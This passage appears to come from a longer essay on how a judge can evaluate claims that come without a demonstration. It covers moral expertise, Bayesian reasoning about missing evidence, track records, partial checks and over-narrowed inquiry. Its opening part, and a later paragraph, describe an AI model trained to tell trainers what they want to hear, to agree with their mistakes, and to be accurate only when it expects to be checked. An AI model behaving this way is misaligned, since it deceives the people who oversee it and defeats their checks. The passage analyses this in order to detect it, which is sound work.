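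Both models answer correctly when the trainers can check, but on other questions the honest model reports what it has learned, while the pleasing one gives whatever answer sounds most believable. Training may also produce the pleasing model more easily, because a model that is good at predicting people can predict what its trainers want to hear, while the honest model needs additional machinery to translate what it has learned into language.

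Training can even favor the pleasing model over the honest one when the truth is counterintuitive. If trainers can check 900 of 1,000 training questions but confidently believe something false about ten of the others, the honest model loses reward on those ten and the pleasing model loses none. Training would then teach the model to agree with the trainers' mistakes.

Soundness (premise 3) fails here because false answers can pass every check the trainers have. Asking many related questions makes lying harder, since all the answers have to be consistent. This works best against models that are bad at lying, because a more capable model can work out one believable story and answer every question from it.

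Developers could also question two models that can't communicate and reward them for agreeing, in the hope that the truth is the easiest thing to agree on. Christiano thinks this scheme is unlikely to work. Two models that try to please the same trainer could agree just as well by each predicting what that trainer expects to hear.

He is somewhat more hopeful about using a model from an earlier stage of training to check a later one, which could work if dishonesty appears suddenly enough to notice. Researchers could also examine a model's internal workings for signs of which strategy it follows. Honesty might also take less computation, because the pleasing model has to compute the truth and then what to say about it. In 2020 he saw no clear solution, but thought there were enough possible approaches to make the problem worth pursuing.

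### Moral claims and cognitive islands

Around 1785 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote, but never published, an essay arguing that sex between men, then punishable by hanging, should not be a crime. Most people in Britain now agree with him, but it is hard to say what he could have shown a skeptical reader at the time. Their agreement is not an independent test of his claim, since we judge him right by our own moral views.

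The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that this is a general difficulty with moral expertise. We can check a weather forecaster's reliability by seeing whether it rains, which takes no skill in forecasting. To check whether someone is reliable about right and wrong, we have to compare their answers with our own moral judgments, which are what we wanted help with. We can test the person in many ways, but we can't tell whether the tests bear on the claim, so premise 4 fails.

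The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls a subject a *cognitive island* if only an expert can recognize another expert. He says this happens when outsiders have no test for expertise in the subject and it isn't connected to another subject in which they do have one. Car repair isn't an island, because a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the car starts. Theoretical physics is hard for outsiders to judge, but it isn't an island either, because it is connected to engineering, and outsiders can see that bridges stand and phones work.

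Some philosophers conclude that outsiders on a cognitive island can't find an expert. Nguyen thinks this is too pessimistic, but he warns of what he calls a *runaway echo chamber*. A person with slightly bad moral judgment is likely to choose an adviser who shares the fault. The adviser's teaching makes her judgment worse, so the next adviser she chooses is worse still. Each adviser seems wise to her, and she may be sincerely looking for the best one.

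Checking moral arguments for consistency gives some protection, though many terrible moral systems are consistent. Bentham's opponents argued that sex between men threatened the population because it produced no children. He replied that by this reasoning monks deserved an even worse punishment. A reader could see the force of this reply without already agreeing with Bentham, because it used his opponents' own principle. But it refuted only one argument for the law against sex between men, and his opponents could have stayed consistent by condemning monks too.

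Agreement is useful evidence if people reach their views independently and are more often right than wrong. Both conditions are doubtful when everyone has had a similar upbringing. Nearly any panel of respectable Englishmen in 1785 would have rejected Bentham's claim, and a judge who consulted more panels would have become more confident in the wrong answer. Agreement among people from very different traditions is better evidence, but a moral truth that almost nobody has noticed yet will also fail this test.

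A judge can also test how well an adviser gets facts right, since moral arguments usually depend partly on facts. Defenders of the law against sex between men claimed that it made men weak. Bentham replied that the Greeks and Romans tolerated such sex and had formidable armies, which any reader of history could check. An adviser who keeps getting such facts wrong deserves less trust on moral questions that depend on them. But getting the facts right doesn't show that an adviser has good moral judgement, because someone can understand suffering extremely well and use that knowledge to be cruel.

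The table lists the premise that fails for each kind of claim, and how likely a judge who insists on a demonstration is to reject a true claim of that kind.

| Kind of claim | What fails | Risk of wrongful rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or costly to test, such as a new drug | The judge can't yet afford the check | High until the test is complete, then low |
| A warning of a one-off disaster | The decisive check would cause the harm | Very high, unless smaller tests capture the danger |
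| Evidence that is unsafe to publish | The claimant can't safely pass a public check | Moderate if trusted experts can inspect the evidence, high if they can't |
| Skilled advice in a situation that can't be repeated | There is no check that good advice can pass | High, especially for an adviser with a short record |
| Facts that only the claimant can reach | False answers can pass every available check | High, especially when the truth looks wrong to the judge |
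| Moral claims | The judge can't tell whether a check bears on the claim | High, especially when nearly everyone shares the same mistake |

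## How to treat a claim that comes without a demonstration

A judge could handle every hard case by accepting only what the claimant has demonstrated. This rule is easy to follow, gives claimants a reason to produce demonstrations, and keeps skilled talkers from winning by persuasion alone. But it also keeps the judge from accepting true claims that come without a demonstration, and these are far more common in some fields than in others.

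### What a missing demonstration shows

The lack of a demonstration is stronger evidence against a claim in fields where most true claims come with one. Suppose a judge hears 1,000 claims, half of them true, and 1% of the false ones pass the check. In a field where 90% of true claims come with a demonstration, 50 true claims and 495 false ones come without, so a claim without one has a 50 in 545 chance of being true, or about 9%. In a field where only 10% of true claims come with a demonstration, 450 true claims and 495 false ones come without, and the chance is about 48%, barely below the original 50%.

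In general, if *c* is the share of true claims that come with a demonstration and *s* the share of false claims that pass, a missing demonstration has a likelihood ratio of

(1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

The table applies this to three priors, with *s* at 1%.

| Prior | *c* = 90% | *c* = 50% | *c* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 9% | 34% | 48% |
| 90% | 48% | 82% | 89% |

An essay on the website Read the Sequences makes the same point about fossils. Few animals leave any, so a gap in the fossil record is very weak evidence that a species never existed.

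The judge has to estimate *c* carefully, because a true claim can lack a demonstration even when one is possible. The claimant may not know how to produce it, may not have the money, or may not realize that anybody wants it. If claimants could demonstrate 90% of true claims but only half of them would do so, *c* is 45%, and a claim that started at 50% drops to 36% instead of 9%. Asking for the demonstration is therefore worthwhile even if the judge expects a refusal, because a refusal is more informative than the absence of a demonstration nobody requested.

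A missing demonstration counts most against a claim when the claimant could easily have provided one. Suppose sellers have products of quality 1 to 5, all equally common, and can prove the quality for free. If buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average, a 3, then sellers with a 4 or a 5 will speak up. The silent ones now average 2, so those with a 3 speak up as well, and this continues until only sellers with a 1 have no reason to. People often don't reason this far. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment with a game of this type, in which players disclosed favorable information and withheld the rest. Many of the players receiving the information were not skeptical enough about what they hadn't been told, at least until they had repeated feedback.

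Some scientists count missing evidence against a hypothesis even where they never expected to find much. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, argues that this is normal in the study of the distant past, and that a purely probabilistic account can't make sense of it. He defends the practice because missing evidence prompts researchers to examine the other assumptions behind the hypothesis. A probabilistic account can accommodate weak evidence, so I'd be wary of calling it refuted, but examining those other assumptions is good advice for judges too.

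A judge can ask why a claim comes without a demonstration. The answer is a second claim, which may be easier to check than the first. For instance, if the claimant says that publishing the evidence would be dangerous, the judge can ask for a trusted expert to inspect it in private. If the claimant refuses that too, the danger of publication becomes a much weaker excuse.

The value of *c* also changes over time. The lack of a formal proof used to be weak evidence against a new theorem, but it will become stronger evidence as AI systems make such proofs easier to write.

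"Accept only what is demonstrated" is therefore a good rule for claims that a number has factors, that a program has a security hole or that a conjecture has a counterexample, because someone who is right about these can usually demonstrate it. The rule works badly for warnings, moral claims and the hunches of experienced people, where a judge who followed it would reject true claims almost as often as false ones.

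### When to reject, wait or try

Someone who declines to accept a claim still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a software company says its ordering system would reduce a supermarket chain's food waste, but can't demonstrate this in advance. The chain can reject the offer, wait for a study that will settle the question, try the system for a month, or sign a ten-year contract now. The table gives invented payoffs for these options, in thousands of dollars, and the average result at three probabilities that the claim is true.

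| Choice | If true | If false | At 1% | At 9% | At 48% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the study | +60 | −5 | −4 | +1 | +26 |
| Try for a month | +90 | −20 | −19 | −10 | +33 |
| Sign for ten years | +100 | −500 | −494 | −446 | −212 |

With these payoffs, the chain should reject the claim if it thinks the chance that the claim is true is below about 8%, wait if it is between 8% and 33%, run the trial if it is between 33% and 98%, and sign at once only if it is above 98%. So it can be sensible for the chain to act on a claim it thinks is probably false, as long as it can undo the action.

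Waiting is useful only if evidence will arrive. If no study could settle the question, waiting amounts to rejecting the claim. A trial is worth running only if a failure would show up before it did much harm, so it is a poor test of anyone who might behave well for a month to win the contract.

Semmelweis's colleagues could have used this reasoning. Handwashing took a few minutes, and they could stop at any time. The death rate eventually fell by about nine women in every 100, so a doctor who gave the theory only a 10% chance should still have expected washing to save about one life per 100 patients.

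Ignoring a warning of disaster is often the irreversible choice. If a delay would prevent the disaster and do a hundredth as much harm, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. But a claimant can exploit this reasoning by exaggerating the stakes. A one-in-a-million chance of receiving $1 billion has an expected value of $1,000, so by this reasoning a swindler could justify any request by naming a large enough sum. The judge has to estimate the stakes himself and treat the claimant's figure as another undemonstrated claim.

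### Trusting a claimant's record

A judge who can't check a claim may still be able to assess the person making it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He considers the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias and past success, and thinks past success may be the best guide.

Judging an expert by her earlier answers seems to require the expertise that the novice lacks, since he would have to know which of them were right. Goldman's solution is that a novice may be unable to check a statement at one time but able to check it at another. His example is the prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 couldn't tell whether this was true, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on the day will know. If an astronomer keeps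 making such predictions correctly, a novice can conclude that she has some special way of knowing, without understanding what it is.

Repairs work the same way. A driver who can't tell what is wrong with his car can still watch a mechanic work on it and see that it runs afterward. Goldman adds that success is unlikely to be luck when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine from tens of thousands.

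The inference from a record to a new claim has three steps:

1. The claimant's checked claims were nearly all right.
2. The unchecked claim comes from the same knowledge and methods, and the claimant has taken as much care over it.
3. The unchecked claim is therefore probably right too.

If 100 randomly chosen claims all turn out to be right, the judge can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the claims in the group he sampled are wrong. He can't apply that figure to claims outside the group. The astronomer's eclipse predictions support her claims about the orbits of planets, but they are weaker evidence for her claims about the chemistry of stars and almost no evidence for her claims about the stock market.

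Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) half-seriously proposes deciding which economists to trust by finding those who believed that people settled the Americas before the Clovis culture, back when this was a fringe idea. There may be a general skill of telling good arguments from bad, but an economist who believed every fringe theory would also pass this test, so the judge would also have to count the fringe ideas that each economist got wrong.

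The second step is the weak one, because a claimant may be reliable only when he expects a check. Suppose a careful claimant is right 95% of the time whether or not he expects a check, while an opportunist is right 95% of the time when he expects one and 50% when he doesn't. Their records on claims they expected the judge to check will look the same. A judge who began 80% sure that a claimant was careful will still be 80% sure after 1,000 such checks, and should give a claim he didn't expect to be checked an 86% chance of being right.

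Christiano's pleasing model would behave like the opportunist. A good record can also mislead because a forecaster who knows nothing can pass some forecasting tests.

The remedy is for the judge to check some claims that the claimant thought nobody would check. If five of these all turn out to be right, the judge's confidence that the claimant is careful rises from 80% to 99%. He can use a slow or expensive method, because he needs it for only a few claims. But this doesn't help with claims that nobody could ever check, and the claimant can often recognize those as easily as the judge can.

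Many people who have to judge a claim can't check the claimant's track record. Goldman points out that a juror, for example, can't investigate how often each expert witness has been right. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, Goldman accepts this as some evidence that the first expert knows more. He gives less weight to quick, smooth replies, because coaching can produce them. When claimants are selected for persuasiveness, even answering every objection may reflect skill at rebuttal rather than knowledge.

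Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first expert when he is right than when he is wrong. If she would agree 90% of the time when he is right and 30% when he is wrong, her agreement triples the odds that he is right. Devoted followers who always agree with him add no evidence, even if there are 1,000 of them.

A source's interests are often easier to discover than its track record. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may have sponsored better drugs, but it is still a good reason for anyone judging a claim to check who funded the research.

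### Teaching the judge

A claimant who can't give the judge a way to check a claim may be able to teach him enough to see the point for himself. The best test of this is in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, where Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles, ideas from AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself.

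The researchers looked inside AlphaZero's network for patterns that seemed to represent strategic ideas. They kept those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. Without being told what the ideas were, each grandmaster then solved puzzles based on three or four of them, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and tried new puzzles on the same ideas.

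| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero first moved it further, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. Although the bishop took two moves to reach a square it could have reached in one, the pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. After studying this idea, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to two of four.

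The results are encouraging but limited. Scores rose on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The second set of puzzles may have been easier for some players, and Schut and colleagues note that the lessons may just have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to rule this out. The researchers ran that comparison only on the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned much more from examples of the idea than from random positions. It is also unclear whether a club player could learn ideas that some of the best players in the world found very complicated.

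Using lessons as a substitute for a check has a more basic problem. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters' scores show that they became better at predicting AlphaZero. In chess this is harmless, because the program's victories are separate evidence that its moves are good. But a student of a false theory also gets better at predicting what his teacher will say, and may feel that he understands the subject. To tell whether he has learned something true or only how to predict the teacher, the judge has to use what he has learned on a task that the teacher doesn't grade, such as winning games.

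### Checking part of a claim

A judge can often check parts of a claim that he can't check as a whole. Suppose an engineering firm says a new bridge will pay for itself, and this is true only if three things are:

- 20,000 vehicles a day cross the river now
- the bridge will cost no more than $40 million
- traffic will double within 20 years

The judge confirms the first two parts of the claim by counting the vehicles and getting a binding offer to build the bridge for $40 million. He gives the third part, the forecast, a 30% chance. The whole claim therefore has a 30% chance, because it fails if any part does. A judge who treats the claim as two-thirds proved, or averages the three figures to get 77%, is wrongly letting the vehicle count raise his confidence in the forecast.

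Getting the first two parts right is slight evidence for the third, since a firm that got them wrong would probably be careless about the forecast. But nearly any competent firm would get them right. If firms with wrong forecasts get them right 95% of the time and firms with correct forecasts always do, finding them right raises the probability that the forecast is correct from 30% to 31%.

A dishonest claimant can exploit this by demonstrating whatever is true and easy to show, which worked on the weaker AI judge in the debates about invented continents. An honest demonstration can mislead in the same way if it covers only one step of a larger claim, as Google's zero-knowledge proof does.

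Partial checks are much better at refuting a claim than at confirming it. If the judge counts only 8,000 vehicles, the firm's case fails and he can ignore the forecast. He should therefore choose for himself which part to check, starting with the one most likely to fail if the claim is false. This won't work for an obfuscated argument, in which nobody can tell where the flaw is.

The calculation is different when the parts are separate pieces of evidence and the conclusion doesn't need all of them. If a report cites 50 studies and the judge finds that it describes ten of them accurately, he has good reason to trust its account of most of the others, provided the ten were chosen at random. If the claimant chose them, the judge has learned little about the other 40.

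### Whether the demand narrows inquiry

If judges reward only what they can check, claimants may stop working on anything else. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen develops this objection from an argument by the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who feared that experts who had to justify themselves to the public would invent reasons the public could follow. Nguyen thinks the effect can be worse, because experts may also stop doing things they can't justify to outsiders.

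One of his examples is Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors. For much of its history, it judged them mainly by how little they spent on staff and administration. Any donor can understand such a figure, so charities competed to lower it, and some cut so many staff that they became less effective.

Research on scientific discovery points to the same conclusion. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) studies how information about one fairly good option can stop people from looking for a better one. Suppose five researchers each choose a project in each of two rounds, and everyone sees the first round's results before the second. A known project pays 5. Each unknown project has a 20% chance of paying 10 and otherwise pays 2.

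Anyone who chooses the known project twice gets a total of 10. A researcher who explores alone can expect 3.6 in the first round and 6 in the second, a total of 9.6, so she doesn't explore. If all five tried different unknown projects, at least one would probably find a project worth 10 per round that everybody could use, and each could expect a total of about 12. But each would do even better by leaving the exploring to the others.

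In a laboratory game with five projects, Hoelzemann and colleagues found that revealing a medium-value project reduced groups' chance of finding the best outcome by 56% and their earnings by 5%. They then examined research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases. Where scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000, a later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely than where the early finds were poor. Finding a moderately promising gene also delayed the breakthrough by 2.8 years on average. The effect was weaker where researchers competed more.

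AI may add to the problem. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) analyzed 41.3 million papers and linked the use of AI to a 4.63% narrower range of topics, as research moved towards areas with plenty of data. None of these researchers studied judges who demand demonstrations, but they found that people crowd into areas where results are visible, so a strict demand for demonstrations would likely have the same effect.

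The main reply is that accepting unchecked claims does more harm, especially when claimants are skilled persuaders. In the earlier example of 10,000 counterintuitive claims, 100 of them true, a judge who accepted every convincing one let in 80 true claims and 6,930 false ones. If he instead accepts only demonstrated claims, in a field where 10% of true claims and 1% of false ones pass, he lets in 10 true claims and 99 false ones.

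The credulous judge accepts 70 more true claims but also 6,831 more false ones, so his policy is better only if accepting a true claim does at least 98 times as much good as accepting a false one does harm. If claimants were less skilled and convinced him of only 7% of false claims, it would have to do only about 8.5 times as much. Demanding demonstrations can therefore be excessive among honest amateurs and right among professional persuaders, even if the check is equally incomplete for both. Nguyen similarly concedes that close oversight is most justified where corruption or bias is likely.

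This reply justifies being strict about what to accept, but the objection is about what people investigate, and the standards for the two can differ. A research funder could reserve part of its budget for ideas that nobody can yet check, and choose among them partly by the applicants' track records. This would pay for exploration that individual researchers prefer to leave to others, and the funder could still refuse to treat any of those ideas as established until somebody found a way to test them.
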